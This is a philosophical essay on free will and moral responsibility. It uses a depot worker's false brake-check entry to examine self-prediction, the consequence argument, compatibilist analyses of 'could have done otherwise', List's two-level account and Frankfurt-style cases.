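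The sceptic Gregg Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, begins his reply with an example from his own life. One morning he considered the weather and the people he might meet, and decided what to wear, while believing that causes beyond his control determined his decision. He is more certain that he deliberated while holding this belief than he is of any argument that doing so is impossible. He also thinks that Betty can deliberate, even with the neuroscientists at work. The causes of the button press pass through her own decision, whereas the causes of the billiard shot don't pass through Alex at all. Cohen anticipated an exception for the agent's own decisions and called it ad hoc. Caruso disagrees, and Cohen himself described the dispute as a stalemate.

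Caruso is right that Betty has a part in what happens and Alex has none. But Betty's judgement about which button is better makes no difference to which one she presses. If the coin selected the left-hand button, she will press it even if she concludes that Oxfam should have the money. Since she knows this, it is hard to see what she would be deliberating for. It may be better to accept Cohen's verdict on Betty and deny that it extends to determinism. In a deterministic world, Dana's conclusion about the brakes can be one of the causes of what she does, so that she would have acted differently if she had concluded something else. Cohen replies that people can deliberate while believing that they may act against their better judgement. His example is a man supervising a children's party who thinks he ought to help a friend move furniture that evening, but suspects he will be too fed up to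 do it. This man believes only that his judgement might fail to guide him, whereas Betty believes that hers will have no effect. Determinism gives nobody a reason to believe that their judgement will have no effect.

### Predicting what one is about to choose

Dana can believe in determinism without knowing what she will do. If she believed a forecast of her choice, she would know, so even if determinists can deliberate, a person who knows the outcome may not be able to. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that while someone is deciding between options, she cannot assign a probability to her taking any of them. An example in Stephen White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* shows why this view is attractive. Suppose you are wondering whether to get up, and you judge that you will probably stay in bed. That judgment is no reason to stay,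 and it is no reason to get up either, because if you got up because of it, it would no longer be true.

The decision theorist James Joyce agrees that "I will probably do it, so I should" is bad reasoning, but denies that we need to ban the probability in order to avoid it. In the decision theories he considers, the value of an act A is

Exp(A) = Σ P(S‖A) × u(o[A, S])

The sum is over the possible states of the world, S. P(S‖A) is the probability of a state given the act, such as the chance of catching measles given that you had the vaccine, and u is how good the outcome of that act in that state would be. The formula doesn't include the probability that you will do A, so you can have an opinion about that probability without it affecting what you ought to do. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* points out an exception. If Bob enjoys proving forecasts wrong, a forecast about what he will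 do affects how much he will enjoy each option, so he can reasonably take it into account.

Joyce's position draws partly on David Velleman, who argued in a 1989 essay that people have what he called epistemic freedom. Saying to yourself "I'll get up now" usually helps to make you get up, and saying "I'll stay here" would have helped equally to make you stay. You may therefore assert either one without waiting for evidence, and be right whichever you assert. In this respect everyone is a little like the suggestible agent in the table, except that we write our own forecasts and usually have reasons for the one we choose. Earlier events could still determine which of the two sentences you say, but Velleman thought that people mistake epistemic freedom for a gap in the causes of what they do.

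Velleman's view also explains the feeling of freedom better than Spinoza's appeal to ignorance does. On his account, even an agent who knew a great deal about the causes of her choice would find that reaching either conclusion about what she will do would make that conclusion true.

In *Prediction and Decision*, a draft paper for the Aristotelian Society, Pamela Hieronymi (2026) argues that people can be certain what they will do and still have to decide to do it. Predicting means answering whether you will do something, based on evidence, while deciding means answering whether to do it, based on what you think speaks for and against it. You might decide to lose a match because someone has paid you. If you instead predict that you will lose because your opponent is better, you have not decided to lose, however strong your evidence is.

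She thinks philosophers have confused being certain of an outcome with being unable to affect it. Suppose you have a genetic condition with a 30 per cent chance of becoming a fatal illness, and nothing you do will change that chance. The outcome is uncertain, yet there is no point in trying to decide it. In what she calls the happy cases, the outcome is certain because your decision is. Suppose a friend who knows you well assures you that you will adopt a child, and you believe her. You still haven't decided, because you don't yet see the reasons as your friend expects you to. As you come to see them that way, your confidence in her forecast grows, and you can keep deliberating without putting the forecast out of your mind.

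This conflicts with Pereboom's requirement that a deliberating agent be uncertain what she will do, and with Fink's view that someone who learns her decision in advance can deliberate only while she is not thinking about what she learned. A defender of Pereboom could say that the person in Hieronymi's example is very confident but not quite certain. But even if she were certain, she would still not appreciate the reasons for adopting the child, just as a student who reads in a textbook that a theorem is true still has to find the proof.

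In the happy cases, the forecast agrees with what the agent thinks she ought to do. In Dana's case the two would conflict, because her evidence would lead her to believe that she was going to sign, while her reasons would lead her to believe that she shouldn't. Hieronymi calls such cases unhappy, and in them self-knowledge can make an agent more responsible.

### What foresight adds to blame

Suppose Dana had known for months, without any forecasting machine, that after a bad night, on an evening when the depot was short of staff and her recent checks had found nothing wrong, she always felt a strong urge to sign without looking. This is a tiny part of a complete record, but she could have used it by asking a colleague to countersign her forms, swapping shifts or telling her supervisor.

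In the original story, Dana met the knowledge condition because she knew, as she signed, that the entry was false. The Dana with foresight also knew that a false entry was likely when it was still easy to prevent. If she did nothing, she can deserve blame for that as well as for signing, and she cannot excuse herself by saying the temptation took her by surprise.

Philosophers often explain blame for earlier failures with the tracing principle, the rule that blame for a present act may rest on an earlier free act that led to it. The standard example is a drunk driver. By the time he hits a pedestrian, he may be too drunk to see her or to brake in time, so he lacks the control that blame usually requires. We still blame him for the collision because he freely started drinking while sober, knowing he would be driving home. If someone had secretly put alcohol in his lemonade, the collision would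 have had an equally complete causal history, but the blame would have no earlier free and knowing act to rest on.

The tracing principle depends on control and foresight much more than on tracing causes. A complete record of causes goes back past the driver's first drink to his upbringing and beyond, and nothing in it marks one event as more important than another. Someone applying the principle searches this record for a choice that the driver controlled and whose likely result he could foresee, and stops there. The principle also assumes that some choices are free, so it is no reply to a sceptic who denies that any are.

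Dana resembles the driver only if she had lost control by the time she picked up the form. If exhaustion had left her unable to think about what she was signing, she could be blamed for the entry only because of her earlier decision to work that shift. In the original story she could still think clearly. White notes that people are often directly responsible for bad behaviour they could have predicted, and that being predictable does not make it like an illness they failed to prevent. Dana would then deserve blame directly for signing and separately for taking no precautions.

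It may still seem wrong for Dana to plan around her own misconduct. The philosopher Berislav Marušić argues that someone who predicts from evidence what she will do, when it is up to her, treats the matter as if it were not up to her. White's opening example supports this view. A friend who has come into some money says he will probably gamble it away at the track. You tell him he shouldn't, and he agrees but explains that he is only making a prediction. His evidence may be excellent, but he is talking about his own conduct as if he had no say in it.

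Refusing to make such predictions can be irresponsible too. Professor Procrastinate, a stock character, has good reason to write a review but knows that if he accepts the invitation, he will probably never finish it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a finished review is worth 10, declining so that someone else can write it is worth 6, and accepting but never delivering is worth 0. If he has a 20 per cent chance of finishing, accepting is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average, so he should decline. Hieronymi agrees that it would be irresponsible of him simply to resolve to do better. White replies to Marušić that someone can doubt whether a resolution she makes today will hold without denying that breaking it would be her own doing.

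White nevertheless thinks calculations like Procrastinate's can permit too much. Pierre's friend has told him an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to let this one out eventually, so he tells it now, when it will make him popular. If he really is going to betray his friend anyway, doing it when he gains popularity has a better result than doing it when he gains nothing. But Pierre is treating his weakness as an opportunity rather than managing it.

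White's solution is to restrict which reasons can justify settling for the second-best option when the agent expects to fail at the best one. Some reasons for preferring the second best to failure are also reasons for preferring it to the best option, but the reasons for the best option outweigh them. Pierre's wish to be popular is one such outweighed reason, since keeping the secret would have meant giving up popularity. White holds that expecting to fail does not make these outweighed reasons count. The remaining reasons do count, and they must be enough on their own to justify the choice. Someone who knows that she will be cruel to her mother on the telephone may send an email on Mother's Day instead, because sparing her mother's feelings was also a reason to make a kind call. Pierre could tell the secret now if he expected that he would otherwise blurt it out later, when it would do his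 friend more harm.

For Dana, A is to work the late shift and check every bus, B is to swap the shift, and C is to work it and sign falsely. She may swap because she is worried about the passengers. She may also be glad of an evening at home, as long as the worry alone would have been enough. But if she reasons that she is bound to make a false entry eventually, and so might as well make it tonight and catch the early train, she is doing what Pierre did. Her forecast does not excuse her, even if it is accurate.

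Another of White's examples fits Dana's choice about whether to confide in her supervisor. Patty is giving up smoking but keeps an almost full packet of cigarettes, because if she starts again she will have saved about $10. Saving money doesn't conflict with giving up, so White's rule permits it, yet her attitude seems wrong. He tentatively suggests that anyone attempting something difficult should care more about succeeding than about limiting what they lose if they fail. Dana might similarly keep quiet because a supervisor who knew about the temptation would punish her more severely if she gave in to it. She would face that punishment only if she signed falsely, and keeping quiet to avoid it leaves the passengers less safe.

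Foresight adds to blame only when the agent could have used it. Everyone knows in a general way that tired people cut corners, and knowing this would hardly count against Dana. Learning how her schooling had shaped her temperament would not have helped her much either, unless she could tell from it which evenings to watch for. If she had asked for a second signature and the depot had refused, her foresight would count in her favour, and some of the blame would shift to the depot.

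If Dana read a forecast that she would sign and then signed, the forecast could affect blame in different ways. She may have taken it as a warning and signed anyway, though she could have acted on it, which is worse than signing without a warning. She may have been suggestible, in which case the opposite forecast would also have come true, and whoever chose which one to show her shares the blame. Or she may have been unable to act on it. The forecast would have been equally accurate in each case, so we can't infer from its accuracy whether she was able to heed it.

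## What "could have done otherwise" means

Most people would hesitate to blame Dana if she could not have done anything but sign. Philosophers call the idea behind this hesitation the principle of alternative possibilities (PAP), which holds that a person is morally responsible for an act only if she could have done otherwise.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) supports the principle with the example of Kurt, who steals John's lunch in a cafeteria. We blame him until we learn that a bully forced him to do it, or that a neurological disorder compelled him. It also seems unfair to blame anyone for what she could not avoid. But people who have lost their alternatives have often lost something else too, such as the capacity to think clearly, and a doubter can say that this is why we excuse them. Harry Frankfurt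 devised thought experiments that take away the alternatives and leave everything else in place. Suppose for now, though, that PAP is true. The classic argument for incompatibilism then needs only one more premise:

1. A person is morally responsible for an act only if she could have done otherwise.
2. If determinism is true, nobody could ever have done otherwise.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody is morally responsible for anything.

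Compatibilists who accept PAP have to reject premise 2, so they have to explain what "could have done otherwise" means. It must mean more than that a different act was logically possible. The encyclopedia's example is a skydiver who has just jumped from her plane. We can describe her floating in mid-air without contradicting ourselves, but she can't do it. It also can't mean that the agent feels she has a choice. A smoker may feel sure he can resist a cigarette when he can't, and his sister may feel helpless when she could resist with a little effort.

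What a person can do also depends on which facts we hold fixed. Keyne hands his wallet to a mugger who threatens to kill him. If we hold fixed only that Keyne controlled his arm and knew how to refuse, he could have refused. If we also hold fixed that he was rational and valued his life far more than his money, it seems he couldn't. Much of the dispute about premise 2 is over which facts to hold fixed when we ask what Dana could have done.

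### The consequence argument

When incompatibilists ask whether someone could have done otherwise, they hold fixed the entire past and all the laws of nature. Their best-known argument for premise 2 is the consequence argument, which Peter van Inwagen published in 1975 and developed in a 1983 book. The argument is that neither the distant past nor the laws of nature are up to us, so what follows from them isn't up to us either.

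The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* goes through a formal version. Np means that p is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether it is. □p means that p is logically necessary, and p → q means "if p, then q". Van Inwagen used two rules:

- **Alpha:** from □p, infer Np.
- **Beta:** from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq.

Alpha is hard to dispute, because nobody has any choice about a truth of logic. Van Inwagen supported beta with examples such as this one: if nobody has any choice about whether the sun explodes, or about whether all life on earth ends if it does, then nobody has any choice about whether all life on earth ends.

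Let H be a complete description of the state of the world at some time before people existed, let L be a statement of all the laws of nature, and let D be the statement that Dana signs.

1. □((H & L) → D). This is determinism: the past and the laws together guarantee that Dana signs.
2. □(H → (L → D)). This is line 1 rearranged.
3. N(H → (L → D)). This follows from line 2 by alpha.
4. NH. Nobody has any choice about the distant past.
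5. N(L → D). This follows from lines 3 and 4 by beta.
6. NL. Nobody has any choice about the laws of nature.
7. ND. This follows from lines 5 and 6 by beta, and it means that nobody, including Dana, had any choice about whether she signed.

Any other true statement about what people do could take the place of D.

Van Inwagen's argument does not rest on a fallacy found in a similar-looking argument. It is logically necessary that if it will rain tomorrow, it will rain tomorrow. Even if it will rain, it does not follow that the rain is logically necessary, because what follows necessarily from a fact need not itself be necessary. In lines 4 and 6, van Inwagen says that H and L are true and also that no one has any choice about them. He then uses beta to infer that no one has any choice about D.

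None of the argument's seven lines depends on anyone knowing what H and L are. If the argument works, it applied to Dana before anyone compiled her record. If the causes in the record left a 30 per cent chance that she would walk out to the bus, line 1 is false and the argument fails, however complete the record is.

### The untossed coin

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that beta is invalid. They first proved that alpha and beta together imply a third rule, that N(p & q) follows from Np and Nq. Because p → (q → (p & q)) is logically necessary, alpha gives N(p → (q → (p & q))). Applying beta with Np gives N(q → (p & q)), and applying it again with Nq gives N(p & q).

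They then described a fair coin that nobody tosses, though somebody could have. Let p be "the coin does not land heads" and q be "the coin does not land tails". Both are true. Nobody had any choice about p, because tossing the coin could not have guaranteed heads, and nobody had any choice about q for the same reason. But somebody did have a choice about whether both were true, since a tossed coin would have landed heads or tails. So Np and Nq are true, but N(p & q) is false. Since alpha is valid, beta must be invalid.

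Van Inwagen accepted this in 2000 and replaced N with a stronger notion. N*p means that p is true and would *certainly* still have been true if people had done anything else they were ever able to do. The coin is no longer a counterexample, because somebody could have tossed it, and then it might have landed heads. N*p is therefore false, and so is N*q.

Alicia Finch and Ted Warfield kept N and replaced beta with a more cautious rule, which lets us infer Nq from Np and □(p → q). They apply it to the past and the laws taken together. If nobody has any choice about whether H and L are both true, and D follows from them with logical necessity, then nobody has any choice about D. The coin example shows that someone can have no choice about either of two things separately and still have a choice about the pair, but Finch and Warfield assume N(H & L) from the start rather than deriving it. It is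 hard to think of anything like a coin toss that would give someone a choice about H and L together. The counterexample therefore exposed a real mistake in van Inwagen's logic but did little to help compatibilists.

### If she had chosen to

The oldest compatibilist answer, called the conditional analysis, is that "Dana could have checked the brakes" means "if Dana had chosen to check the brakes, she would have". It goes back to Hume, and G. E. Moore (not the Michael Moore who criticised Morse) gave a well-known version in 1912. On this reading Dana could have done otherwise, because nothing would have stopped her from checking the bus's brakes if she had chosen to. Determinism doesn't change that, because it implies that she was never going to choose to check, but not that she would have failed if she had.

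If this is what having a choice means, beta fails, and so does the more cautious rule that Finch and Warfield proposed to replace it. The premises would then be true, because nobody who tried to change the past or the laws would succeed. But the conclusion would be false, because Dana would have checked the brakes if she had tried. Incompatibilists answer that they are more confident in van Inwagen's reasoning than in any such analysis.

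There is good reason to distrust the conditional analysis, which says that a person could have done otherwise if he would have done otherwise had he chosen to. A drug addict's craving may be so strong that he can't even try to resist it. It may still be true that he would have refused the drug if he had chosen to. The analysis then implies that he could have refused, even though he was unable to make that choice.

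Michael Moore complained that Morse had no worked-out theory of "could have done otherwise". He tries to repair the analysis by adding a second conditional. It must be true that the agent would have acted otherwise if she had chosen to, and that she would have chosen to if she had wanted to badly enough. The addict presumably fails the second test, while Dana passes both. If she had cared enough about the passengers, she would have chosen to go out to the bus.

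List (2023), in *Mechanical Choices*, a reply to Moore's book of the same name, argues that two conditionals are no better than one. On the usual theory, such a conditional is true if its second part holds in those possible situations where its first part holds that are most like the actual one. If determinism is true, even the most similar situation in which Dana wanted badly enough to check might differ from the actual world as far back as the Big Bang. Both of Moore's conditionals could then be true even though it was impossible for her to check, choose to check or want to check. List concedes that this objection relies on incompatibilist intuitions, and that followers of G. E. Moore will count the result as a merit of their view. They can say that "impossible" here means only "impossible given the whole past and the laws", which is the sense in dispute.

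Another problem for Michael Moore's tests is the Dana who signs because someone has threatened to kill her son. If she had chosen to refuse, she would have refused, and if she had wanted to refuse badly enough, she would have chosen to. So she passes the tests, just as the Dana in the original story does. Her excuse has to be that she had no *reasonable* alternative, which is how Morse described such cases. A compatibilist can build this into the meaning of "could", but must then decide what it was reasonable to expect of her before saying what she could have done.

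Reading the record would not make either conditional false, though it might reveal that one had been false all along. Perhaps the yard gate was locked that evening, or an illness left her unable to choose to get up. A single page describing that obstacle would be enough to show this, without the rest of the record.

### Lewis on breaking the laws

David Lewis answered the consequence argument in 1981 without analysing ability. He imagined that determinism is true and that he kept his hand down during a vote. If he had raised it, either the distant past or the laws of nature would have been different. An incompatibilist concludes that Lewis could have raised his hand only if he had the absurd power to change the past or the laws.

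Lewis replied that this runs together two claims about what he was able to do:

- He could have done something such that, if he had done it, a law *would have been* different.
- He could have done something such that, if he had done it, he would thereby have *caused* a law to be different.

The second ability would be incredible, but a compatibilist is committed only to the first. On Lewis's theory of conditionals, if Dana had gone out to the bus, the past would have been exactly the same until shortly before she decided to go. Then something that the actual laws rule out would have happened, perhaps the firing of a few nerve cells, so the laws would have been slightly different. But this event would have come before her decision, so neither her decision nor her walk would have caused it.

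Other compatibilists say instead that the laws would have been the same and the past different. Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, call them multiple-pasts compatibilists and those who follow Lewis local-miracle compatibilists. Both groups have to give up something many people find obvious, either that we can act only in ways consistent with the actual past or that we can act only in ways consistent with the actual laws.

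Suppose a concert hall admits only people who bought a ticket last week. If Dana were in the hall tonight, she would have bought a ticket, but her being there would not have caused her to buy it. Lewis draws the same distinction between what an act would require and what it would cause. But if Dana didn't buy a ticket, she can't get into the hall, even though being there wouldn't require her to change the past. An incompatibilist thinks that determinism limits us in the same way, so that we can do only what requires no difference in the past or the laws, whether or not we would cause that difference.

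A defender of Lewis can answer that a doorman would stop Dana if she tried to go into the concert hall, but nothing would have stopped her if she had tried to go out to the bus. This reply is fair, but it again makes ability depend on what would happen if one tried, so it again faces the problem of the agent who can't try. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Lewis defeated the charge of absurdity, but leaves open which account of the limits on our powers is right.

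Lewis's reply is also a problem for van Inwagen's repair. N*L means that nobody can do anything such that, if she did it, the laws might be different. Lewis denies this claim, which is stronger than the claim that nobody can break a law. The repaired argument is valid, but its premise about the laws is no longer one that everyone must accept.

With a complete record and knowledge of the laws of nature, Dana could say exactly where her history would have had to differ for her to check the brakes. The difference might be whether one nerve cell fired at two minutes past nine. She would then know which difference was required, but some difference was required all along, and on Lewis's view she could have done otherwise anyway.

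### Abilities as dispositions

Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara have each defended a newer version of compatibilism, on which abilities are dispositions, or something close to them. A glass is fragile even when nobody touches it, and it remains fragile when wrapped in padding that would keep it from breaking if dropped. Similarly, an agent could have acted otherwise if she had a disposition to do so in suitable circumstances, whether or not those circumstances arose.

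A thing can have a disposition even when the matching simple conditional is false. A machine might be set to harden a fragile glass the instant anything touched it. The glass is fragile now, but "if someone struck it, it would break" is false. Philosophers call such a disposition finkish, because it disappears whenever anyone tests it. An agent's ability might be finkish too, so Michael Moore treats his two conditionals only as a test for ability and not as its definition.

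The dispositional account supports the claim that Dana could have checked the brakes that evening. She had checked brakes forty times in a row, which is good evidence that she was disposed to do so when she had reason to. Missing one check does not show that she had lost that disposition, any more than a day in the cupboard shows that a glass is no longer fragile.

But a disposition is something a person has in general, and PAP seems to require something on the particular occasion. Susan Hurley, whom List quotes, distinguished this kind of disposition from "an outright possibility of acting otherwise", which she thought requires that the agent's acting otherwise be causally possible with everything else held constant. Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, adds that critics have found both the conditional and the dispositional accounts at odds with the ordinary meaning of "could".

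The account also has to specify the suitable circumstances. Dana was disposed to check the brakes on an ordinary shift, but perhaps not when she was exhausted and the depot was short of staff. If determinism is true and we add details from the record until we have described that evening completely, the only thing she was disposed to do in those circumstances was sign. A defender has to stop adding details earlier, and needs a reason for stopping that doesn't assume she was able to check. One possible reason is that we never describe dispositions in full detail. For example, we call a glass fragile even if it stayed whole in the exact conditions it was in all day.

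The record matters to this account in much the same way as it does to the conditional analysis. It would count in Dana's favour if it showed that illness had already destroyed her disposition to check, but not merely because it lists a cause for everything.

### List's two levels

List finds all these readings too weak. He wants "could have done otherwise" to mean that more than one action was actually possible for Dana, without any "if" condition, and he thinks this could be true even if physics is deterministic.

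List starts from the fact that we can describe the same system at different levels. For example, each molecular state of the atmosphere may lead to exactly one next state, while the same temperature and pressure may lead to a thunderstorm on one occasion and not on another. List regards the coarser description, in terms of temperature and pressure, as no less real than the molecular one.

People also admit two descriptions. Dana's *agential state* consists of her beliefs, desires and intentions and what she is doing, while her *physical state* includes every particle in her body and its surroundings. A difference in her agential state requires some difference in the physical state, but not the reverse, since moving one molecule need not change what she believes or wants. Many physical states can therefore realise one agential state. Cyr and Gilley reduce List's model to two moments and two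 possible physical histories, which we can fit to Dana as follows:

| History | Physical state at 9.00 | Agential state at 9.00 | Physical state at 9.01 | What Dana does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | X | A | Y | Signs |
| Not actual | X* | A | Y* | Goes out to the bus |

The physical level is deterministic, because X can lead only to Y, and X* only to Y*. But A is the same in both rows. In A, Dana is tired, remembers forty good checks and knows that she hasn't looked at these brakes. Someone who knew only that she was in A could not deduce what she would do next, because A is consistent with both acts. List calls an act *agentially possible* at a time if it occurs in some possible history with the same agential past up to then. So signing and going out were both agentially possible for Dana at nine o'clock.

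The model shows that an open agential level is consistent with a deterministic physical one. List thinks people really have such alternatives because the human sciences can't do without them. To explain why someone votes for one party, we have to suppose that she could have voted for another, and that she considered both and chose between them. He thinks we may treat whatever our explanations require as real, as long as it is consistent with the rest of science. In *What's wrong with the consequence argument* (2019), he accuses van Inwagen of a category mistake. He argues that the consequence argument mixes two levels of description, because H and L belong to physics, while "Dana signs" and "nobody has any choice" belong to the description of agents.

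### Which physical state was the actual one

Dana's record appears to settle what the model left open, because it shows that her physical state at nine o'clock was X. If X* never occurred, it is hard to see how a history that starts from X* could give *her* an alternative.

Cyr and Gilley object that Dana had no genuine alternative. State A could have had a different physical realisation that would have led to a different act, but that realisation was not the actual one. They argue that List gives up the assumption that the past is fixed without saying so, since the physical past in the second row of the table differs from the actual past. In their view, he therefore needs to give the same defence as any other compatibilist and has not done so.

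Wright illustrates the objection with a machine that fires atoms at a slit. If an atom goes through, a red light comes on, and if it hits the surface around the slit, a green light comes on. The machine is deterministic, but small differences that nobody can see send some atoms through and not others. If we leave those differences out of the description, each firing could turn on either light. But if a detector measures one atom's velocity just after its release and shows that it will go through, Wright thinks we can no longer say that the green light could come on this time, only that it sometimes does.

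Wright makes a parallel argument about people. Suppose you stay in London one Saturday instead of visiting a friend in Manchester. If determinism is true, the atoms of your body could not have been anywhere else that day. If they couldn't have been elsewhere, neither could your body, and you can't go to Manchester without your body. List would object that the second step moves from what is physically possible to what is possible for an agent. Wright admits that the step would beg the question without independent support, and offers the machine with the slit as that support.

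Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, objects to List's definition of what an agent can do. On that definition, only the agential past limits what she can do, so physical determinism can't take away her alternatives. An incompatibilist would never accept this definition. Birch suggests leaving open which histories are possible for an agent and adding the principle that a history is possible for her only if it is also physically possible. He can then rebuild van Inwagen's argument across the two levels, with one extra premise, that nobody has any choice about which physical states realise which agential states. He also thinks that mixing the two levels is not a category mistake, because "I cannot stop a virus mutating" combines the "can" of agents with a physical-level event and still makes sense. He allows that List may reject the added principle.

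List argues that the alternatives in his account do not merely reflect our ignorance. Whether a system is deterministic depends on the level at which we describe it, he says, and it would be arbitrary to count only the lowest level, since we don't think ecosystems are less real than electrons. Discovering that the physical state was X does not change what is possible given A. He also thinks a predictable choice is still a choice. His friends can tell what he will order in a restaurant because he dislikes alcohol, but he still chooses it.

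This answer is enough to show that List's alternatives don't depend on ignorance. A is a real feature of Dana's situation whether or not anyone knows about it, and a complete record would include it alongside X. Wright's detector doesn't create a new problem for List either. The atom was on course for the slit before anyone measured it, so if the green light was impossible after the reading, it was already impossible before. The detector only makes the fixed course harder to overlook. List and his critics therefore disagree about determinism, and Dana's record changes neither side's verdict. List says she could have gone out to the bus even though we know she was in X, and his critics would deny this even if nobody had ever found out.

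The record alone couldn't establish that Dana had an alternative in List's sense, because it covers only what happened and so contains X but not X*. To find out whether A left more than one act open, we would have to work out what the laws imply for physical states that never occurred. If every state that could have realised A would have led to her signing, she had no agential alternative at nine o'clock, and under List's theory we would have a reason to excuse her.

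It is harder to say whether agential possibility is the kind that blame requires. In private correspondence that Wright reports, List argued that responsibility belongs to the agential level, so we should look there for its conditions. Wright replies that a theory can explain a practice without justifying it. An anthropologist may need to mention a people's gods to explain their rituals, but this doesn't show that the gods exist or that the rituals achieve anything. Similarly, we may need to describe people as having options to explain their votes, but those options may not be enough to make them deserve blame. List treats free will as necessary for responsibility but not sufficient. He also sees no good reason to think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and would rather they apologised and made amends.

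List's view also shares a problem with libertarianism. In the table, the Dana who signs and the Dana who goes out have the same beliefs, desires and thoughts at nine o'clock. They differ only in some physical detail that means nothing to either of them. If Dana had been in X*, she would have done the right thing, but nothing about her as an agent explains why she was in X instead. Critics of libertarianism say that an undetermined choice is a matter of luck, and the same objection seems to apply to Dana's choice on List's view. He can reply that her intention still made the difference, since she wouldn't have signed without intending to. That is true, but it doesn't explain why she formed that intention rather than the other one.

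An incompatibilist who believes in PAP could learn more from a complete record than any of the compatibilists could. Together with the laws, it would show whether Dana's past left more than one act open to her. If signing was the only one, she could not have done otherwise and is not to blame. If there was a 30 per cent chance that she would go out to the bus, she may have had the kind of alternative that PAP requires. But whether she had that alternative at nine o'clock does not depend on anyone reading the record.

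## Frankfurt-style cases: blame without alternatives

Whether Dana could have done otherwise matters to blame only if PAP is true. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argued that PAP is false because a person can deserve blame for an act he could not have avoided.

### Black and Jones

Threats, hypnosis and compulsions usually make it impossible for someone to act differently and also make him act as he does. Frankfurt looked for cases in which something makes an act unavoidable without bringing it about.

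Frankfurt began with a man called Jones, who has already decided to do something when somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Jones might be so stubborn that he ignores the threat. He might panic, forget his earlier decision and act from fear alone. Or he might take the threat seriously and be ready to give in, but still act entirely for his original reasons. Frankfurt excuses only the Jones who panics. The Jones who was ready to give in would have done the same thing anyway, but the threat was not why he did it.

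One could object that even this Jones was free to defy the threat and accept the penalty. Frankfurt therefore added a character called Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain act but would rather not reveal this. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If he sees that Jones is going to decide on anything else, he will make Jones decide to perform the act and carry it out, perhaps by using a potion, hypnosis or direct control of Jones's brain. But Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and Black never intervenes. Frankfurt thinks Jones is just as responsible as he would have been without Black.

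In Fischer's (1982) *Responsibility and Control*, Black is a neurosurgeon who plants a mechanism in Jones's brain while removing a tumour. If Jones shows an inclination to vote for Carter, a computer will make him decide to vote for Reagan. Jones votes for Reagan on his own, and the computer only monitors him. Dana's case can take the same form. Suppose Black needs the bus on the road and has secretly put a device in her head that would make her sign if she were about to decide to go out and check. She signs for the same reasons as before, and the device does nothing.

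Fischer (2012) traces the idea to John Locke, who imagined a man who wakes in a locked room and stays because he likes the company, unaware that he could not leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Locke's man could still have decided to leave, and he may be responsible only for deciding to stay. Black's device removes this alternative because it controls the decision as well as the act.

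### The argument against PAP

Frankfurt's argument has four premises:

1. Jones could not have done otherwise, because Black would have made him decide and act as he did.
2. Black's readiness to intervene did nothing to bring about Jones's decision or his act.
3. If a fact did nothing to bring about an act, and the agent would have done the same thing for the same reasons without it, that fact does not affect whether he is responsible.
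4. Without Black, Jones would have been responsible.
5. So Jones is responsible although he could not have done otherwise, and PAP is false.

Frankfurt supports premise 3 by explaining that we usually accept "I couldn't have done otherwise" as an excuse because we assume the person is telling us why they acted. If Dana found out about the device years later and offered it as her excuse, she would be disingenuous, since she would know it wasn't why she signed.

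Premise 3 seems too broad, however, when applied to things people fail to do. Fischer reports an example from Carl Ginet about a man who believes he could stop the rain by saying a certain prayer, but doesn't bother to say it. His inability to stop the rain had nothing to do with why he failed to stop it, yet he is surely not responsible for the rain continuing. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Bob, who sees a robbery and decides not to call the police, unaware that every telephone in the city is dead. We can blame Bob for not trying to call, but it is doubtful that we can blame him for not calling.

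Fischer and Mark Ravizza once concluded that responsibility for an omission requires an alternative while responsibility for an act does not, though they later withdrew this. Dana failed to check the brakes, which was an omission, and made a false entry, which was an act. If the yard gate was locked that evening and she never found out, she may not be to blame for the unchecked brakes, but the locked gate does not excuse her for writing that she had checked them.

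Frankfurt considered replacing PAP with the principle that a person is not responsible if he acted *because* he could not have done otherwise. He rejected this because people who offer that excuse usually also mean that they didn't really want to do what they did. His final version is that a person is not responsible if he acted *only* because he could not have done otherwise. This excuses the Jones who panicked but not Dana, even with the device in her head, because she had her own reasons for signing.

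### Flickers of freedom

Black's plan still seems to leave Jones with alternatives. Jones could at least have shown the inclination that would have set off the device. He could also have failed to vote for Reagan *on his own*, because if Black had stepped in, the vote would have been Black's doing. Fischer calls these alternatives "flickers of freedom", and defenders of PAP have argued that they are enough to make Jones responsible.

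Van Inwagen gave an early argument of this kind. He held that an event could not have had different causes and still been the same event. A vote that Black caused would therefore have been a different event from the vote that Jones actually cast. Van Inwagen held that Jones was responsible for his actual vote, which he could have prevented, but not for the more general fact that he voted for Reagan in one way or another, which he could not have prevented.

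Fischer doubts the principle about events. If the Emperor of Japan had ordered the attack on Pearl Harbor in different words, it would seem odd to conclude that a different attack took place. But his main answer does not depend on this. When we say a person could have done otherwise, we mean that she could have done something else as a result of her own reasoning. If Black had intervened, his device would have overridden Jones's reasoning. Fischer thinks van Inwagen has confused the ability to do otherwise deliberately with the mere possibility of something different happening.

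Some defenders of PAP reply that even a slight alternative matters, because it indicates that nothing determined Jones's choice. But then Jones is responsible because his choice was undetermined, and the alternative is only a sign of this. Others say that Jones could have refrained from deciding on his own, and that this is enough of an alternative. *Moral Responsibility, Alternative Possibilities, and Acting on One's Own* answers this with a case in which the agent could not have avoided deciding on his own.

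Fischer's answer is convincing as long as Dana knows nothing about the device. She could have had a passing inclination to check the brakes and lost control of herself a moment later, but people don't mean this when they say she could have done better.

### How Black knows what Jones will do

Black has to act before Jones decides, so he needs a sign of what Jones is about to decide. Frankfurt suggested that Jones's face might always twitch when he is about to choose one option, and never when he is about to choose the other. Robert Kane and David Widerker based an influential objection, now called the dilemma defence, on this sign. Either the sign that keeps Black idle guarantees that Jones will decide as Black wants, or it doesn't.

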